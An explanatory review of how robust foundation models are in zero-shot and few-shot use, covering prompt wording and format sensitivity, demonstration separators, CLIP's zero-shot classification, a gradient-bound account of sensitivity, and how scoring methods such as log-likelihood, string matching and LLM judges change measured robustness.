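# Robustness of zero-shot and few-shot learning in foundation models

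## Zero-shot and few-shot use of foundation models, and what robustness means

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind, and image-text models, which match pictures with written descriptions, are another. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2021) chose the name to stress that these models are central to later systems but incomplete. It also warned that every system adapted from a foundation model inherits the model's defects.

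People can apply a foundation model to a new task without training it further. In zero-shot use, they give it only an instruction or a list of class names. In few-shot use, they add a few labelled examples, usually in the prompt (the text the model receives). Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when the wording, the examples or the data change.

### How a language model answers

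A language model takes the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability P(w | context) to every possible next token w. A token is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain how next-token prediction can do the work of a classifier. Take sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. The user places the text in a prompt that breaks off just before the verdict, then compares the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". Here is such a task in both forms:

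| Part | Zero-shot prompt | Three-example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the review is positive or negative. | Decide whether the review is positive or negative. |
| Demonstration 1 | (none) | Review: I laughed from start to finish. Sentiment: positive |
| Demonstration 2 | (none) | Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative |
| Demonstration 3 | (none) | Review: Superb acting and a clever plot. Sentiment: positive |
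| Test input, set in the template | Review: It takes its time, but I left the cinema smiling. Sentiment: | Review: It takes its time, but I left the cinema smiling. Sentiment: |

The prompt template is the fixed text "Review: … Sentiment: …", into which each new review is inserted. A demonstration is a review in that template with its answer filled in. If, after the zero-shot prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.46 to "positive" and 0.21 to "negative", with the rest spread over other tokens, the answer is "positive". Choosing the more probable label in this way is called log-likelihood scoring. The alternative is to let the model generate text freely and extract the answer from it.

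Demonstrations shift the model's output probabilities without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. This is called in-context learning because only the context and the activity inside the network change. Fine-tuning does change the weights, typically using thousands of labelled examples. Instructions without demonstrations work as well as they do largely because of instruction tuning, an extra round of training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

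Few-shot prompting became prominent with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on more than two dozen datasets with no demonstrations in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. They drew the demonstrations at random from each task's training data. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

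In the original GPT-3 paper, the benefit of demonstrations depended on the format and on the model. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one demonstration and 86.4% with many. Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank for the prompts with demonstrations, so both the format and the number of examples changed. They suggested that the models needed several examples to pick up the new pattern. The smallest model lost almost 20% in the few-shot setting.

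The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompting has since shrunk for some tasks. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave Qwen2.5 models eight worked solutions before each mathematics problem. In most settings the models did no better than with a plain instruction to reason step by step, and the examples mainly set the format of the answer. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained a good deal from the examples, so the finding is limited to strong models on mathematics.

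### How CLIP classifies an image

For images, the corresponding landmark is CLIP, an image-text model also from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

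To classify a photograph, the user writes one description per class, for example "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog." The text encoder converts each description into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. If s_k is the cosine similarity between the photograph and the description of class k, the probability of that class is

p(k) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ),

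where the sum runs over all classes and τ, the temperature, is a number learned in training. The class with the highest probability is the answer. A small τ magnifies small differences. Training allowed 1/τ to reach 100, and at that value similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 become odds of about 20 to 1. A description that moves a similarity by a few hundredths can therefore change the answer.

Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, without using any of those images.

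The wording of the descriptions also affected accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Putting the name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the name alone, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues use "few-shot learning" to mean training a small classifier on labelled images, whereas in work on language models the term usually means including demonstrations in a prompt.

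### Four changes that a robust model should withstand

CLIP also kept its accuracy better than classifiers trained on ImageNet when the kind of image changed, which drew attention to zero-shot models as a possible route to robustness. In December 2023 NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, hosted the *Workshop on robustness of zero/few-shot learning in foundation models (R0-FoMo)*. Its organisers wanted to revisit older research on adversarial training and on adapting models to new data, this time with few or no labelled examples. They invited both empirical and theoretical work (R0-FoMo Workshop, 2023), and the accepted papers included corrections for biased answer probabilities, a study of how image compression affects CLIP, and mathematical accounts of in-context learning.

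"Robustness" covers several things in this literature, and a model can have one without another. The sentiment task is enough to tell them apart.

If someone rewords the instruction as "Is the following review positive or negative?", the answer should stay the same, because the review and the meaning of the instruction have not changed. Neutral layout changes, such as a line break before "Sentiment:", should not affect the answer either. Prompt sensitivity is how much outputs or scores vary between prompts with the same meaning.

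The demonstrations can also vary while the wording stays the same. A user might pick three other film reviews, reverse the order of the three in the table, or use two negative reviews and one positive. As long as the labels are correct, each set illustrates the same rule, and the right answer for the test review is still "positive".

If the demonstrations are still film reviews but the test input is a kettle review, such as "It boils quickly, but it leaks," there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from (here, in the prompt) and the data it is tested on. More exactly, this is a covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed but the rule linking inputs to answers, p(y | x), has not, since a complaint about a kettle is negative for the same reasons as a complaint about a film.

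Kettle reviews are nevertheless common on the web, so they are probably familiar from pretraining, the original training on broad data. Reviews in a language that rarely occurs in the pretraining data would be less familiar. A labelling rule can also be new to the model. For example, the demonstrations might label a review "positive" whenever it mentions money and "negative" otherwise. If no such rule appeared in training, this is a task shift, and the model must infer the rule from the demonstrations alone. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised patterns from its training, a question that later theories of in-context learning address.

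Robustness to rewordings and new demonstrations is easier to test than robustness to the two shifts in data. If the test reviews stay the same, any difference in the answers comes from the prompt. But if accuracy falls from 92% on film reviews to 85% on kettle reviews, the kettle reviews might just be harder. A fair test needs a reference point, such as accuracy on the same kettle reviews when the demonstrations are also kettle reviews.

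### Measuring sensitivity

Let two models classify the same 100 reviews under five prompts that mean the same. The accuracies, in per cent, are invented:

| | Accuracy under prompts 1 to 5 | Mean | Spread | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80, 78, 81, 79, 62 | 76 | 19 | 7.1 | 62 |
| Model B | 90, 88, 91, 89, 72 | 86 | 19 | 7.1 | 72 |

Mean accuracy is the average over the prompts. Spread is the best accuracy minus the worst. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and worst-case accuracy is the lowest figure in the row. Model B's mean accuracy is ten points higher than Model A's, but both models are equally sensitive to the choice of prompt.

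Spread is easy to understand but depends only on the best and worst prompts. Without prompt 5, Model A's spread would drop from 19 points to 3. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) prefers the standard deviation because spread is so sensitive to outliers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) use spread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, but point out that two models with the same range can have very different distributions of accuracy within it. Worst-case accuracy tends to fall as a tester adds prompts, so it is not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers of prompts.

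All four measures can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose two prompts each yield 80 correct answers out of 100, but with errors on different reviews. The spread is zero, yet the answers disagree on 40 reviews, and only 60 reviews get the right answer under both prompts. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, examined four language models and found that a phrasing that helped with one input hurt with another. The paper attributed an average of 54% of the variability on single examples to this interaction between phrasing and example.

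"Worst case" can mean the worst single prompt for the whole test set, or the worst prompt for each input separately. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used the second meaning in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, kept the lowest score for each request and averaged those scores. The test estimated how often a model's answers would beat those of GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all phrasings, 9.4% with the worst phrasing of each request and 54.9% with the best. Because the worst and best phrasings were chosen separately for each request, no single choice of wording would produce this 45-point gap across all requests.

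### Better on average, but not always steadier

Real models can behave like Models A and B. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested several models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 48 equivalent formats that differed only in details such as the letters and punctuation marking the options. GPT-5.2-nano averaged 59.7% and the larger GPT-5.2-mini 70.1%, but both had a spread of 4.2 points across formats. In other model families, the spread grew from 3.9 to 5.9 points between a smaller and a larger Gemma-3, and shrank from 9.1 to 2.7 between two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

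Results for text-only models are similarly mixed. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the average score of the Llama-2-chat models rose from 19.5 for the 7-billion version to 29.2 for the 70-billion version, while the standard deviation rose slightly, from 13.3 to 15.6. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small instruction-tuned models on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Spreads across four prompts ranged from 2.8 to 91.6 points, with no reliable relation to model size, though the largest model had only 7.6 billion weights. One of the prompts contained three demonstrations, so the spreads reflect more than rewording.

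*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports a more favourable trend. Within a series of models, sensitivity fell systematically as size increased, and it fell substantially when the prompt went from no demonstration to one. Scale may well help within some families, but there are too many exceptions to infer a model's sensitivity from its size or average score, so measuring it requires a test with several prompts.

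## Changes in the wording and format of the instruction

The method used to generate equivalent prompts determines what a test can detect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instruction. The prompts in later studies range from ones that differ by a single character to ones that have nothing to do with the task.

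### Changing only the layout

FormatSpread, a tool built by Sclar and colleagues, generates prompt formats from a small grammar. A format consists of fields, such as "Review: [text]" and "Sentiment: [text]", joined by a string. Each field has a name, a mark after the name and a slot for the text. FormatSpread keeps the names and their order but varies the capitals, the marks, the spaces and line breaks, and the labels on any list of options. For example, "Review: [text] Sentiment:" might become "REVIEW - [text] || SENTIMENT -". Rules exclude combinations that no ordinary user would write.

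In their main test, Sclar and colleagues varied the prompt format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five demonstrations. They kept the choice and order of the demonstrations fixed, since these also affect accuracy, and used log-likelihood scoring. Across ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning.

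Some of the biggest differences came from tiny edits. In a task with four possible answers, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread, and testing hundreds on every example takes a lot of compute. FormatSpread therefore uses Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. It keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy of each format, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new examples. It then uses the result to refine the estimate for that format. FormatSpread uses half its testing budget to find the best format and the other half to find the worst.

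With 320 formats and a budget of 40,000 evaluations, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. GPT-3.5 may be less sensitive to format, but it was also scored differently. Sclar and colleagues lacked its full output probabilities, so they compared the start of its generated text with the correct answer.

The prompt format can also change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points under a second format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

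There seems to be no simple rule for choosing a good format. Formats that worked well with one model often failed with another. The effects of small edits did not combine predictably either. Sclar and colleagues made two single changes to a format, one after the other, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what a random ordering of the three accuracies would give. A user who keeps each small edit that helps is therefore not guaranteed to get closer to the best format.

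### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi and colleagues generated paraphrases with GPT-3.5-Turbo in three ways. They asked it to rephrase an existing instruction, asked it to describe the task and then write instructions for it, or split this second process into three separate calls. A member of the team then checked every paraphrase. About 90% of the paraphrases were correct for LMENTRY, a set of simple word tasks, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder problems. This left an average of 240 instructions per LMENTRY task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task.

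The full study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and some 6.5 million instances. Its main part used 16 open instruction-tuned models with between 80 million and 15 billion weights. To measure whether different instructions rank the models alike, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W. If m instructions each rank n models, and R_i is the sum of the ranks of model i, then

W = 12 Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

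where R̄ is the mean of the rank sums. W is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings cancel out completely. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. Agreement was similarly uneven on 14 further tasks, where the paraphrases were the work of people and dated from after the models' training.

On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first out of eleven under one instruction and ninth under another. This is an extreme example, because 175 instructions form more than 15,000 pairs and this was the pair whose rankings agreed least. Each accuracy was also measured on 100 test items, which gives a standard error of about five points when accuracy is near 50%, so closely matched models can swap places by chance. Kendall's W is better evidence because it measures agreement across all the instructions, and its low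 values on LMENTRY are hard to attribute to a few odd pairs.

Changing a single word could have a large effect, in opposite directions for different models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46. In a small additional test of OpenAI models, replacing a comma with a colon raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. The prompt asked "Which word is a rhyme for" a given word, followed by the punctuation mark and two candidates.

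Results also depended on how scores were summarized across instructions. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct tied for first place with 74% on its best instruction, but averaged 17% across all instructions. The best score is relevant to someone building a product around one fixed prompt, but the average is more relevant if users write their own prompts. For the OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, so scores from the original instruction may overstate performance in ordinary use.

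Part of this variation may come from how answers are scored. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on the BIG-bench tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid matching and log-likelihood scoring.

### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating one demonstration from the next. They tested 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign, on instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The benchmarks were MMLU (dozens of academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA. The table shows the spread across the separators, in accuracy points.

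| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

The effect of changing an instruction's wording or format depends heavily on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B was very sensitive to these changes on MMLU but almost unaffected on ARC-Challenge. Larger Llama models were not consistently more robust, since the 70-billion-parameter model was somewhat less sensitive than the 8-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks but more sensitive on the third.

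These spreads include separators that few people would choose. The line break, a common choice, gave the best MMLU score for Llama-3.1-8B and the second-best for Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B. But it does not work well for every model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.6 points lower with a line break than with an exclamation mark.

GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Without the question mark and the colon, its scores range only from 61.0% to 78.6%. GPT-4o was also scored differently. A custom filter extracted the answer from its generated text, so an answer in an unexpected form could count as an error.

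In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, either Qwen or Gemma ranks first among the three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, depending on the separator, when all three receive the same one. Llama-3.1-8B leads only if the models receive different separators, which would not be a fair comparison. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead.

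To look for a mechanism, Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a lookup task, in which the prompt lists keys with their values, then asks for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They also measured the influence of tokens on the output by removing them from the prompt. The correct key had 25% more influence when the entries were separated by line breaks instead of spaces. The separator seems to affect whether the model finds the relevant example, at least in this artificial task.

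Fine-tuning can reduce sensitivity to separators. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary instruction data, its MMLU accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across the 30 characters.

### Broader rewrites

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied changes to instructions for open-ended tasks, such as writing essays, code or advice, which benchmarks with one correct answer per question measure poorly. Gemini-2.5-flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Two variants reorganised the wording, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style, two introduced vagueness and two contained typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored each answer from 1 to 100.

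For each instruction, Xie and colleagues computed the mean and the standard deviation of its eleven scores. Across instructions, the two were closely related:

mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation, with R² = 0.70.

Differences in standard deviation statistically account for 70% of the variation in the means (R² = 0.70). The instructions with high means and low variation contained more specialist terms and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues call the relation a scaling law, although it comes from a single answering model and does not involve model size.

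Some of this relation follows from arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and an eleventh scores 35, the one failure lowers the mean from 90 to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 15.8. On a scale that stops at 100, scores that are nearly all high also have little room to vary. The correlation alone therefore cannot show that clear instructions make a model robust.

It is also unclear how much of the variation comes from wording. Adding vagueness or a page of trivia can change how a reasonable reader would understand the request, but the judge compared every answer with the original instruction. Under the scoring guidelines, the judge had to use the full scale and give different scores even for subtle differences. Xie and colleagues do not report a baseline of eleven answers to the unchanged prompt, which would have shown how much the scores vary without rewording.

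In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted to biomedical text on 100 exam questions per test condition. Lexical changes replaced medical terms with near-synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". Syntactic changes rearranged the sentences and sometimes also replaced terms. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original questions to about 96% with lexical changes and 93–95% with syntactic ones.

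Those declines are modest. Alkaeed defines the measure as the proportion of valid responses but calls it "accuracy" in the conclusion, although a valid response is not necessarily correct. In one harmful case from the paper, rearranging a question changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs, but a single example cannot establish how often this happens. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument used). The abstract's warnings about dangerous dosages and omitted findings go well beyond these measurements.

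### Prompts about something else

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that the prompt describe the task. They asked Qwen3.5-27B to write 24 prompts that described a persona, a ritual or a style but still told the model to answer the user's question. A filter rejected any prompt with words connected to the task. The researchers scored the remaining prompts on training questions and had Qwen write variations on the best five. After three such rounds, they used a separate set of questions to choose the best prompt and a third set to measure its accuracy.

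On Qwen3.5-27B, the winning irrelevant prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. PromptWizard, which optimises prompts for the task, averaged 68.0%, and the best general-purpose prompt averaged 60.1%. The irrelevant prompts had no such advantage on the three smaller models. On OLMo-3-7B, for example, they averaged 57.8% and PromptWizard averaged 58.1%.

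Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that raise accuracy, so their results show what a search can find, not how accuracy changes when a user rewords a request. The prompts generally transferred poorly between models. With one prompt for school mathematics, OLMo-3-7B reached 89.7% accuracy but Qwen3.5-0.8B reached only 37.8%. The smaller model reached 53.2% with a prompt found for it.

The form of the requested answer, or the absence of other advice, could explain much of the gain from irrelevant stories. In a further test on difficult science questions, Batorski and colleagues replaced the stories with gibberish and kept only the minimal English that specified the form of the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with the coherent irrelevant prompts. Coherent text did matter for steering the same model toward option A, which it chose in 99.7% of cases with coherent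 text and 56.7% with gibberish.

None of these studies reports separate results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and none tests the strongest models of 2026. Their figures may therefore be too high or too low for such models.

### A mathematical account of the sensitivity

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) use a short calculus argument and measurements inside the network to explain why a model can respond differently to two prompts with the same meaning.

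A language model converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. At the last position in the prompt, the hidden state draws on all the preceding text, and later layers turn it into probabilities for the next token. The part of the model after any given layer is thus a function from a hidden state h to the probability π(y | h) of a particular next token y. Liu and Chu usually take y to be the correct answer, such as "B".

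Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. The quantity of interest is the change in log probability,

Δ log π = log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀).

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Here it gives

Δ log π = ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh + a remainder of order ‖Δh‖².

The gradient ∇ log π lists how fast the log probability changes as each component of the hidden state changes. Liu and Chu drop the remainder, on the assumption that prompts with the same meaning lie close together. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so

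|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖.

For instance, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the log probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can change by a factor of up to about 2.7. If equivalent prompts had nearly identical hidden states, the right-hand side would be close to zero, and the probability would barely change from one prompt to another.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven models, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, and the bound rose across the layers in every model. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers bring pictures of the same class closer together. They argue that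 language models are sensitive because they disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

Sclar and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use a compressed version of LLaMA-2-7B's final hidden state to identify which of ten formats a prompt used, with at least 98% accuracy. Information about the format is therefore still present at the end of the network, where it could affect the answer.

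Liu and Chu also ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of 12 in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73, or a factor of about 2, at three quarters.

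### How much the account explains

A high upper bound permits a large change but does not imply one. In the linear approximation, the actual change is

‖∇ log π‖ × ‖Δh‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the difference in hidden states. If the two are perpendicular, the hidden states can be far apart without affecting the answer at all. This is a realistic possibility, because in a space of 3,000 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.02. Differences between prompts are not random directions, so the angle has to be measured, and the bound leaves it out.

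The bound depends on the hidden states being close. If they are far apart, the remainder in the Taylor expansion may be larger than the term that Liu and Chu keep, and the inequality can fail. A rigorous version would use the largest gradient anywhere on the line between h₀ and h₁ instead of the gradient at h₀. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors, but they assume nearby states to derive the bound and then report large distances to explain the sensitivity.

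The comparison with image classifiers uses distances on different scales. For the classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They cannot have done the same for the language models, where they report a distance of 70. If hidden states become longer in later layers, the distance between them can grow even while their directions stay just as similar. To show a lack of clustering, one would also want to know how far apart prompts with different meanings are.

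Some of the dispersion may be appropriate, because the natural next token depends on the template as well as the question. Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", where a bare letter is the natural continuation. Others end with the list of options, after which a model might reasonably begin a sentence. This could also help explain why, in most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in raw output scores than the question did.

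The intervention shows that the hidden state carries the effect of the wording. It is weaker evidence about the role of distance, because copying one prompt's state into the other almost inevitably narrows the gap. At the final layer, the state alone determines the output, so copying it would eliminate the gap. A stronger test would move the hidden state the same distance in other directions and check whether the output changed as much.

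Better evidence for the bound is that, within each model family, models with a higher average bound showed larger differences in correctness between templates, though each family included only two or three models. The eleven models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families and had at most 4 billion weights, so the pattern may not hold for much larger models.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's internal processing without changing its answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures the joint effects of groups of words on the log odds of the correct answer. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together convey "beginner", which neither word does alone. These joint effects shifted between equivalent templates even when the model's answer stayed the same, and effects involving many words shifted most. Internal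 variation is therefore a plausible condition for prompt sensitivity, but whether a given rewording changes the answer also depends on the direction of the shift and on how close the competing answers already were.

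## How the scoring of answers changes the measured sensitivity

A benchmark score depends on the model's output and on the rule used to mark it right or wrong. If the rule accepts an answer in one format and rejects the same answer in another, a new prompt can lower the score just by changing the format of the model's answers. Many of the large spreads in the previous section, including those from FormatSpread, came from log-likelihood scoring or exact string matching.

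### Three ways to score an answer

Log-likelihood scoring uses only the probabilities of the permitted options, so the model does not have to write a response. In string matching, the model writes a response and a program applies fixed rules to it, for example by searching for "Answer: B". An LLM judge is a second language model that receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning.

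Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, with the options A (Sydney), B (Canberra), C (Melbourne) and D (Perth). Two templates differ only in their last line. The probabilities are invented, and the string-matching rule accepts only a single letter.

| | Template ending "Answer:" | Template ending "Your response:" |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | B | The capital is Canberra. |
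| Probability of A, B, C and D as the first token | 0.03, 0.94, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Log-likelihood scoring | B: right | A: wrong |
| String matching | B: right | no letter found: wrong |
| LLM judge | right | right |

The model's answer is Canberra both times. Under the second template, its most likely output is a full sentence, so the four letters share only 8% of the probability. "A" ranks highest among them, perhaps because it is also an English word that can begin a sentence. The model would count as sensitive to the template under two of the three methods.

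Log-likelihood scoring returns a result no matter how little probability the model assigns to the options. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3 models a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to reply with a letter, and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", the answer to the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. Rescaling the five numbers' probabilities to add up to 1 still produces a forecast.

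Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts did no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader model would get right, with an average AUC of 0.49 (AUC measures ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The average rose to 0.62 when Guo and colleagues began the model's reply for it with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about".

A model's most probable letter can differ from its written answer even when the prompt explicitly asks for a letter. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. The most probable letter differed from the written choice on 10.2% of questions for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B, which usually began by repeating the word "Answer:".

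Wang and colleagues then shuffled the options and measured how much the chosen answers varied, using the entropy

H = −Σ_i P(A_i) log₂ P(A_i),

where P(A_i) is the share of runs that gave answer A_i. H is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if two answers occur equally often. For Gemma-7B it was 0.87 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.56 with the written answers. For Mistral-7B, whose probabilities and text mostly agreed, it was 0.52 either way. Reading the text removed some of the apparent sensitivity where the two disagreed, but a good deal remained.

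### Replacing the scoring rule with a judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues compared the older scoring methods with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 12 templates for each of six benchmarks. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the requested form of reply.

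The clearest case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the lowest log-likelihood scores are weak evidence of what the model would have written.

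Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. For two rankings of K models they used Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_k d_k² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d_k is the difference between the two ranks of model k, and averaged it over all pairs of templates. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Older scoring | LLM judge |
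|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | Llama-3.1 and the three proprietary models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | all seven | not available | 0.81 |

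An average of 0.92 would result if three in five pairs of templates ranked the models identically and the rest differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. The 0.50 on GPQA Diamond is much weaker, so the judge clearly did not make every ranking stable. Small open models may score so close together on such hard questions that chance decides their order.

On MATH, rankings and accuracies were stable whether a rule-based checker or a judge scored the answers. The checker extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to test whether it equals the correct one, so it can accept different ways of writing the same expression. The rule for NarrativeQA counts shared words, and gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". A program can therefore replace a judge if it recognises equivalent answers. However, the MATH prompts also contained worked examples,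 which may have taught the models the expected format.

The improvement also occurs in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised the mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

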